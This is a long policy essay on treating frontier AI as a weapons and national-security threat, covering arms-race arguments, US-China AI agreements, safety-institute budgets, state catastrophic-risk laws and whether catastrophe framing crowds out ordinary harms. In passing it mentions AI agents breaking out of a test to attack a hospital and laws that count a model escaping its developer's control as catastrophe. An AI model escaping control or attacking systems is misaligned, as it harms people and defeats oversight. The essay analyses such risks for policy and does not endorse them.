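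In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, which would speed up progress enormously and could give the leading country a decisive military advantage. He wrote that "the United States must win" and predicted that the government would eventually run the effort. The essay mentions national security about thirty times and humanity six times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that he wanted to protect the "free world" and saw China as the main threat.

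That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a similar position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes its call for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The scientists, by contrast, wanted China and the United States to limit such systems.

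The best argument for racing is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and argued that a country one or two years ahead could pause for several months to make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead could not. But leaders who have spent years calling AI essential to national survival would then have to slow down just as victory seemed close. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its main purpose was to build a bomb before Germany did, but the work continued even after the Allies had good evidence, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

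*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, a government that was falling behind might attack its rival's data centres before the rival succeeded. The leader's advantage may also be short-lived, because skilled spies can bribe or blackmail employees and steal the finished model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that humanity could lose control of AI in an arms race, in which case it wouldn't matter much which country had been ahead.

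A simple model, with invented numbers for illustration, shows how much the case for racing depends on the size of this last danger. Suppose two governments can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the average gain is zero. Any race also carries some chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose 100.

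| Rival's choice | Own choice | Average result if the chance of catastrophe is 5% | Average result if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Race | 4.5 | −12 |
| Races | Hold back | −14.5 | −28 |
| Races | Race | −5 | −20 |

At 5 percent, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 20 percent, it does better by holding back, but only if it trusts its rival to do the same. With these numbers, the change comes at about 9 percent. For both governments to hold back, therefore, each must be persuaded that the danger is large and have a way to check what the other is doing. If one government puts the danger at 5 percent and the other at 20, both will probably end up racing.

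The model leaves out the possibility that joining a race raises the chance of catastrophe, since two racing countries would probably take more risks than one. That increase could be large enough to make restraint sensible even when the rival doesn't hold back. The model also leaves out the possibility that a government may think its own laboratories are much more careful than its rival's, which would weaken the case for restraint.

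### Can fear of terrorists connect the two?

Some people hope the weapons frame can link national and global security. Governments that distrust each other still don't want a terrorist group to have a biological weapon. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states share an interest in keeping their monopoly on force, which an AI model could weaken by giving small groups the power to kill many people. A contagious virus released in Chicago could also reach Shanghai within days.

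The UN Security Council set a good precedent in 2004, when it unanimously required every country to have laws that stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. China, Russia and the United States all voted for the requirement, which did not oblige them to give up any of their own weapons.

Treating AI as a weapons-of-mass-destruction threat best links protecting the nation with protecting humanity when the claim is that AI helps people make such weapons. If officials decide that AI is itself such a weapon, or resembles the atomic bomb, they have a reason to want more of it than their rivals have. Even when the claim is only that AI helps people make these weapons, governments don't all have the same fears. A government with a secret biological weapons programme might want AI to help its own scientists, and one that arms foreign militias may worry less about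 non-state groups in general.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the clearest example of a measure that helps everyone. Before a company makes the DNA a researcher has ordered, it can compare the sequence with a list of dangerous viruses and toxins and check that the customer has a good reason to want it. Screening matters because a chatbot can supply instructions but not the DNA itself. When a Canadian team rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for vaccine research, they ordered the DNA pieces from a company in Germany.

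An American screening law would also protect people in China, because Chinese criminals couldn't buy dangerous DNA from American companies. It would give the United States a reason to want similar rules in China, since a customer refused in Boston could try a supplier in Shenzhen. Neither government would have to slow its AI companies down. The main difficulty is the list of dangerous sequences to screen for, because governments may know about some that aren't public and would be reluctant to share those with a rival that might have a weapons programme.

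Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has more mixed effects. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the US government could require companies to guard their weights to stop China from copying them, which would also make it harder for terrorists and criminals to get a powerful model. China would benefit too, for example if American security kept a dangerous model away from a criminal gang in Southeast Asia.

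But the same security would help the United States stay ahead. Chinese leaders who could no longer count on copying American models might spend more on developing their own or on espionage. Tight secrecy would also make it harder for Chinese experts to check whether the United States was keeping a promise not to build something. Better security is still worth having, but other governments will reasonably see it as partly a competitive measure.

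### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in mid-September 2026 the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Later that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Both describe the subject as "risks and benefits" and neither mentions weapons.

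If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might assume that the US government had ordered the attack. A quick call over the incident channel could prevent retaliation, and it would protect both countries even if they didn't trust each other much.

On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a real step towards treating the danger as shared, but it would require care in biology and chemistry, where detailed test questions can help a weapons maker.

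Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. It mentions no agreement on testing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, gives a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these accounts describes a way to check compliance.

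The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules on AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no contradiction between this and the agreement on military decisions. He was probably right about that agreement, because it doesn't require either country to build less capable AI.

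Sears's theory fits these events fairly well. The two governments have agreed on measures that require them to give up little, much as Nixon gave up weapons he didn't think he needed, but they have not agreed to limit the models themselves. Similar language is weak evidence of deeper agreement. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that American, European and Chinese officials describe the dangers of AI in similar terms but govern it quite differently.

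The talks have not yet tested the idea of a bridge, because nothing in the published agreements deals with terrorists or biological weapons. A joint standard for screening DNA orders would be a much better test, because it would address a danger both governments say they take seriously, and inspectors could check compliance by placing fake orders with companies in each country.

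## What the security treatment gained

The weapons frame has produced little agreement between Washington and Beijing, but its supporters can argue that at home it made officials pay attention sooner, brought money and staff for testing, and gave governments and companies access to unreleased models and secret knowledge. Testing these claims means asking what would have happened without the frame.

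### Faster attention

Politicians would have paid plenty of attention to AI in 2023 without the weapons frame. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, and the European Union had been working since 2021 on an AI law that drew heavily on product-safety rules. The frame more plausibly moved biological risk up the list of dangers. Biden signed his order three months after Amodei's testimony, with particular emphasis on biology. Hersman and Nelson write that Casagrande's test tubes sent "a powerful message" to security officials. This evidence is suggestive, but it consists mostly of timing and the impressions of people who already thought the danger was serious.

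Attention also didn't lead to much preparation. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, experts had warned for more than a year before Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own in 2026. The White House still had to set up a task force in a hurry, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. IFP wants a bigger budget for CAISI, which gives it a reason to stress how unready officials were. Still, the episode suggests that officials respond faster to a working model than to a warning.

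### Money and staff

Budget figures for the two institutes are easy to misread because governments announce funding first, then approve it, and spend it later.

| Budget | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | Planned |
| UK AISI, each year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | Planned |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress approved it |
| CAISI, fiscal 2025 and 2026 together | $10 million | Loan from a federal technology fund |
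| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Requested, but not law by mid-November 2026 |
| All NIST work on AI, fiscal 2025 | $51.0 million | Congress approved it, and NIST committed $38.2 million |

Britain has provided much more money than the United States, but the weapons frame probably wasn't the original reason. In April 2023, ministers announced an initial £100 million for the task force that became UK AISI, and said it would help the country build and adopt safe AI. The next big announcement came in June 2025, four months after the institute added "Security" to its name. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute would get £240 million from a £2 billion package for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which is mainly about economic growth.

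This is a small cut in yearly funding, though it sounds like an expansion. DSIT, the British department responsible for the institute, plans to spend £60 million a year for four years, down from £66 million, and describes the purpose as maintaining current operations (DSIT, 2025). If inflation is 2 percent a year, the budget in 2029/30 will be worth about 16 percent less than in 2025/26. The new name may have helped protect the institute's funding, but it didn't increase it.

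For fiscal 2026, the US Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI, a center within NIST, according to the official statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which follows federal spending. A company blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, says the $10 million matches the two previous years. If so, Congress has not increased the center's funding despite three years of warnings about weapons.

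IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year because it counts half of the $10 million loan. The loan is partly relabelled money, because officials agreed to it before the center got its current mandate, for the narrower purpose of helping federal agencies evaluate and adopt AI safely. However, much of that work overlaps with what CAISI does now.

For fiscal 2027, NIST under the Trump administration requested another $16 million and 34 posts for CAISI, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. Either figure is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal center would need, and far below the $84 million it estimates for one that could do everything in Trump's AI Action Plan. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million, so CAISI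 would get a larger share of a smaller budget.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. But on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of the bill that would provide the money.

Approved money can also go unspent. NIST committed only about three-quarters of its AI appropriation in fiscal 2025 and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 authorised AI posts. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show whether CAISI was slow to hire. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The Associated Press reports that the center's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned a few months later.

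Spending on AI and biology is harder to find. NIST justifies the increase for CAISI partly by citing "chemical/biological-related threats" but gives no separate amount for them. Its list of the 34 posts includes two for senior specialists in offensive hacking and none with biology or chemistry in the title. Some of the scientists could work on those subjects, and other agencies lend CAISI experts, but the list suggests that hacking was a clearer hiring priority than biology or chemistry.

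Treating frontier AI as a weapons threat probably did not bring in much new money. Without it, Britain would probably still have funded a large AI institute, and NIST would still have measured how well AI systems work, as it does for many technologies. The clearest effect was on what the testers studied.

### Access to models and secrets

The case that the security treatment helped is much stronger for access to secret nuclear knowledge. The NNSA had no obvious reason to study chatbots until people worried that chatbots might help someone make nuclear weapons. Without that worry, Anthropic would almost certainly not have received the agency's list of warning signs or built its nuclear classifier from it. Hersman and Nelson think some companies have retreated from their safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. That is harder to establish, because companies also have commercial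 reasons to retreat.

Outside testers would probably have gained at least some access to unreleased models without the weapons frame. Developers were already using them before any government institute existed to request access, and companies benefit when a respected tester finds a flaw before their customers do. The weapons frame gave companies a reason to admit officials as well as contractors, but access varied by agency. IFP reports that CISA, which is supposed to protect power grids and other critical systems from hackers, still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release.

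### Why testing outlived Biden's order

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the institute that had grown out of it kept testing models. Supporters of the weapons frame credit the institute's security purpose for its survival, since a Republican president could easily have closed an office associated with Biden's views on AI safety. They have some good evidence. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute and, as IFP notes, gave it a mandate focused more on national security and foreign AI. The parts of Biden's AI policy concerned with discrimination fared much worse.

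However, a security justification didn't save every measure. Biden's compulsory reporting rules rested on the same fear of weapons, and they ended when his executive order was revoked. The testing that survived was inexpensive and voluntary, which may explain its survival as much as its security purpose does.

AI companies also wanted the center to continue. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for it. A voluntary federal tester is more convenient for developers than a different regulator in each state. The companies' support doesn't rule out the security explanation, because officials may have found their requests easier to grant when they came with a national-security reason.

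Competition with China is probably the best rival explanation for the proposed budget increase. In its request, NIST says the money would promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" before it mentions cyber, chemical or biological threats. The work would include examining Chinese models. About $5 million would fund research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress likewise ask for more money to maintain the country's "edge" in AI. The wording shows which argument officials expected to work, but it doesn't prove what they cared about most, because officials often choose arguments to suit their audience.

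The cyber scare of 2026 came too late to explain why testing survived in 2025, and according to IFP, it also came after the administration had prepared its budget request. But it helps explain why officials have wanted more testing since then, and Trump's June order was only about cyber capabilities. Most likely, fear of weapons, including cyberweapons, helped protect the institute in 2025, competition with China helped it ask for more money, and hacking then became its most urgent work.

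Survival is also a low standard. NIST told Congress that the increase would let it publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 instead of four, but the center stopped publishing them in June 2026. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Congress could make the center more durable by writing it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill from Representative Obernolte that would do this. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would authorise $100 million a year for three years. Even if the draft became law, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

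### The HIV/AIDS precedent

Scholars had this argument about AIDS two decades earlier. In January 2000 the UN Security Council held a meeting on AIDS in Africa, the first time it had discussed a health problem as a threat to peace and security. That July it passed Resolution 1308, which warned that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The resolution's requests were modest and mostly concerned peacekeepers, such as training them to avoid infection and offering them voluntary tests.

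UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, estimated that after the Security Council took up the disease, annual spending on it in low- and middle-income countries rose from about $1.6 billion in 2001 to more than $8 billion in 2005. The Council's attention probably helped, because it brought in presidents and foreign ministers who had previously left AIDS to health officials. But activists were also campaigning hard, and the price of treatment had fallen from over $10,000 a year per patient to a few hundred dollars. President George W. Bush gave a humanitarian reason for the $15 billion in AIDS relief he proposed in 2003, calling it "a work of mercy".

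In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe described a dilemma. He accepted that security language could raise awareness and money, but feared that it would also shift the response from civil society towards armies and intelligence agencies, which might override the rights of people with HIV. Governments could treat soldiers and elites first because they mattered most to national security, and rich countries might help only where their own interests were at stake. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat could also add to the stigma that health workers were trying to reduce.

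Part of his worry about elites applies to AI. The Federation of American Scientists objects that Trump's June order sets no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get powerful models early. A large bank with political connections in Washington might get weeks to prepare while a small hospital gets none.

But AIDS was already killing more than two million people a year in 2000, and doctors knew which drugs worked. Anyone who doubted that the disease threatened international security could still support paying for treatment. AI-assisted weapons have caused no comparable death toll, so the case for spending depends much more on forecasts and tests, and much of the money will have achieved little if the forecasts are wrong.

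Elbe's fear about civil liberties also applies differently to AI. A chatbot has no rights, so the people at risk are its users, particularly foreigners, as the June controls on Anthropic's models showed. Involving security agencies is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for AIDS, because those agencies have knowledge that civilian testers need.

### Tests or public-health defences

Critics can fairly object that security money goes more readily to model tests and intelligence than to hospital beds, disease surveillance or vaccines. An official can show a president a list of models tested this year, while better ventilation in schools looks like ordinary spending until there is a pandemic. NIST's budget request slightly supports the objection, since it would raise spending on AI and cut biotechnology from $58 million to $38 million. But NIST isn't a health agency, and its biotechnology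 work mainly helps industry develop and manufacture products.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. Under this formula, halving the deaths an attack would cause reduces the risk as much as halving the chance that someone can carry it out. Public-health defences also work against a natural virus, or one made with an untested AI model. The federation recommends better public-health plans alongside testing, though it warns against using resilience as an excuse to neglect prevention.

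Defenders of security funding can reply that it has paid for medicine before. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Health officials would have struggled to get that much on health grounds alone for diseases that almost nobody in America was catching. But BioShield's early purchases were mainly for known threats such as anthrax and smallpox. If AI helps someone make an unfamiliar virus, a stockpile of smallpox vaccine may be useless, while good masks and rapid vaccine development would still help.

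## Did the weapons frame crowd out other AI harms?

Efforts to address AI's more ordinary harms may have lost out, along with hospitals and vaccines, while governments tested AI models for weapons skills. Hiring software can discriminate, criminals clone voices to defraud families, managers monitor workers minute by minute, and armies choose targets with unreliable tools. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

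This accusation contains four claims that researchers can test separately. Warnings about catastrophe may have made the public care less about other harms, kept legislators from passing laws on them, drawn away research money, or pushed those harms out of official bodies' mandates. A fall in attention to discrimination or fraud wouldn't prove any of these claims, because something else may have caused it.

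### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited that May, and another 4,800 Americans recruited in June. Some read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

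The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase was not statistically significant after an adjustment for multiple tests.

One result fit the accusation. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed significance after adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi couldn't reproduce the drop in June, when the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Every group in the June study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

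These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about AI catastrophe makes people forget about bias. They are weaker evidence about the weapons frame. The headlines were about existential risk in general, and a warning about a terrorist with a virus may affect people differently. Participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, whereas the public has seen years of news coverage.

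A survey experiment also can't show what officials do. Respondents can give two dangers the same high rating, but a committee chair with time for one more hearing has to choose between them, as does an agency with money for one more scientist. Officials also respond to lobbyists, party leaders and secret briefings, none of which the experiment included. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

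Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people and reviewed other opinion research for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and damaged mental health. If they are right, talk of catastrophe probably hasn't displaced these worries, because it never engaged the public much.

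### What legislators passed

The weapons frame doesn't seem to have crowded out other AI harms in Congress. By early December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law on frontier models and weapons, but it had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Its Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, went on to negotiate over frontier models in 2026.

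This is weaker evidence than it seems, because fake nude pictures of teenagers have obvious victims and almost no defenders, which made the bill unusually easy to support. Congress has passed nothing comparable on discrimination by AI or on surveillance at work. But the weapons frame is a poor explanation for that failure, which began earlier. In 2019, Democrats first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies assess automated decision systems for bias and other harms. It had already failed to pass by the time ChatGPT appeared.

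States have passed both kinds of law. California, New York and Illinois now have statutes on frontier models, and all three use the term "catastrophic risk".

| Law | Signed | Harm that counts, from a single incident | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion in property damage | 15 days |
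| New York RAISE Act | Final version on March 27, 2026 | Over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or "more than one billion dollars in damage" to property | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | Over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or "more than $1,000,000,000 in damage" to property | 72 hours |

The California text, as copied in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts such harm only if a frontier model gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a CBRN weapon; acts with "no meaningful human oversight" to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same three routes in almost the same words, as does the engrossed version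 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature.

All three texts exclude information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than such a model, which is close to a legal version of uplift. CBRN weapons are only one of three routes to catastrophe, so these laws don't depend entirely on the weapons frame.

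The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries and banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of it, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final law covers smaller disasters but mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The later changes also brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois went further than either state on enforcement and was the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

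These definitions leave out most of the harms that critics worry about. Hiring software that unfairly rejected 100,000 people wouldn't create a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws, because nobody would have died and no single incident would have caused a billion dollars in damage. Thousands of separate frauds probably wouldn't qualify either. The omission matters less because these laws are exceptions among state AI laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which focus on subjects such as bias and discrimination.

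The state legislatures working on catastrophic AI risks were also working on ordinary harms. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). One requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York adopted rules on chatbots and on disclosing synthetic media, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. ZwillGen (2025) also found states considering rules on AI in mental health treatment and automated decision-making.

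Not every bill on ordinary harms succeeded. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Opposition from business explains the veto more simply than fear of weapons does. Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. It would have affected employers across the state, while SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

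The weapons frame could still crowd out other AI harms through a bargain in Congress. Some companies want a federal law on frontier models that overrides state rules. If members agreed to override state laws on chatbots and hiring in exchange for bioweapons tests, people would lose protections they already have. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not have overridden those state laws.

### Where research money went

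Research funding is harder to track because funders don't classify their grants by whether they address weapons risks. A grant to study whether models deceive their users, for example, could count either way.

Public pledges suggest that funding for work on ordinary harms grew during the same period. In November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his executive order, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI that included workers' rights and democracy. In October 2025, another group of foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme that also focused on how AI affects people's lives and work. The foundations might have spent some of this money on similar projects anyway. The UK AI Safety Institute, which tested AI for weapons skills, also offered grants for research on how AI could harm society, including through deepfakes.

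The clearest loss to research on other AI harms was in grants from the US National Science Foundation, which said in April 2025 that it had ended those that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on diversity and misinformation. The weapons frame doesn't explain these cuts, because the agency did not need the money for weapons research and also ended grants that had nothing to do with AI. Weapons research may still have displaced other work inside particular universities or companies, for example if a professor who once studied bias moved to model testing because the jobs paid better. Such moves wouldn't appear in public grant announcements.

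### What the renamed institutes dropped

Official mandates give the accusation its strongest support. In November 2023, the British government planned for its new AI Safety Institute to evaluate whether AI models could help with weapons, as well as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they listed its subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

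British ministers removed one ordinary harm, bias, from the institute's remit in the same announcement that emphasised weapons. But they kept fraud and child abuse, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work wouldn't change, which suggests that it hadn't been doing much on bias. The institute has continued to study whether AI models can manipulate people. Security language led officials to favour harms caused by criminals over harms caused by careless banks or employers.

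US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute that June and said it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He didn't mention discrimination, but he did give the institute work on foreign competition, including a search for hidden backdoors in rivals' models, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

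Work on discrimination had already begun to disappear. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had rewritten its agreement with outside researchers who worked with the institute. The earlier version encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. The new one removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The removal of "AI safety" counts somewhat against the idea that the weapons frame crowded out other harms, because researchers on catastrophic risk use that phrase most.

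The Trump administration's hostility to anti-bias work explains these changes better than the weapons frame does, because the administration also cut such work where no weapons programme competed with it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. The instruction covered cases against landlords and employers whether or not they used AI. In July his AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guidance on AI risk. That December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in the same order he criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

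British ministers faced different pressures. They renamed their institute three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". A *Politico* headline said Britain was dancing to his tune. The timing doesn't prove that Vance caused the change, and ministers also wanted a closer focus on economic growth and national security.

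But the weapons frame probably made these decisions easier in both countries. A minister who ended the institute's work on bias but kept its work on bioweapons could say that it was concentrating on the most serious dangers, while one who closed it would have had to explain why the government no longer cared about dangerous AI. The frame seems to have been a convenient justification for a cut that officials wanted for other reasons. Without warnings about AI-assisted weapons, the American administration would most likely still have removed the work on discrimination, and might have closed the institute as well.

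### Neglect within security policy

Other critics think the frame has led governments to neglect some security dangers. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race and existential danger has lowered safety standards for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies.

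Engineers who design nuclear or aviation systems traditionally start from an agreed level of acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Some industrial standards also set a maximum failure rate. In the strictest category, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

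Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" but often leave out the agreed level of risk and the particular use. The companies test what a general model can do, such as whether it can help with a weapon, and try to make it follow human intentions. These tests don't measure how often the model will mistranslate an intercepted phone call. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that Israeli forces used such models to transcribe and translate communications when choosing targets in Gaza, although the models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. They also criticise a Pentagon task force that relied on general capability tests and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

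The best reply is that a test for knowledge of nerve agents was never meant to certify targeting software, and a government can require both kinds of test. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly blame claims about an arms race and existential risk rather than the fear that a chatbot could help a terrorist. Armed forces also have their own reasons to adopt AI quickly, including the fear that an enemy will do so first. In at least one company, concern about bioweapons didn't push out concern about military AI. Anthropic, an early source of the weapons warnings, lost its Pentagon business in 2026 partly because it didn't think Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare.

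Khlaaf and Myers West are still right that military AI needs its own standards, and the state laws don't provide them. All three definitions of catastrophic risk exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". If a faulty model contributed to 60 civilian deaths in a lawful American air strike, none of the definitions would cover them. States have little power over the armed forces, so Congress would have to close this gap.

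Gupta and Reddie criticised the computing threshold in Biden's order and think such rules overlook smaller systems built for war. They describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset designed to train a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model can be small enough to escape every law based on computing power. They also note that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that American export rules allowed.

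They would define AI weaponization by what people intend to do with a system or what it can already do. Officials would test systems for chemical and biological skills, hacking, and military uses such as finding targets. In a chemistry test, a model would have to work out how to make a toxic molecule, because a model that can recite facts about nerve agents may be unable to plan a synthesis. They criticize how governments measure the danger, but CBRN weapons remain among their main concerns. Their definition also includes psychological harm, such as disinformation that incites violence, so it could bring more subjects under security policy than the weapons frame does now.

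The best reply is that a law can use a computing-power threshold without treating computing power as the danger. SB 53 has the same threshold as Biden's order, but uses it only to decide which developers the law covers, and defines catastrophe by its effects. It also requires California's technology department to review the definition of a frontier model every year. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller models may become dangerous and require further legislation. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who must publish a safety plan, but the law does nothing about a small military model, and a state law probably couldn't.

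Hersman and Nelson worry that fear of a pandemic has crowded out concern about other weapons. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical weapons or improvised explosives. Hersman and Nelson think attacks with these weapons are more likely, and that someone planning one today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". AI could also help such a person get around export controls and hide the evidence. A company that watches only for pandemic viruses could miss these earlier signs.

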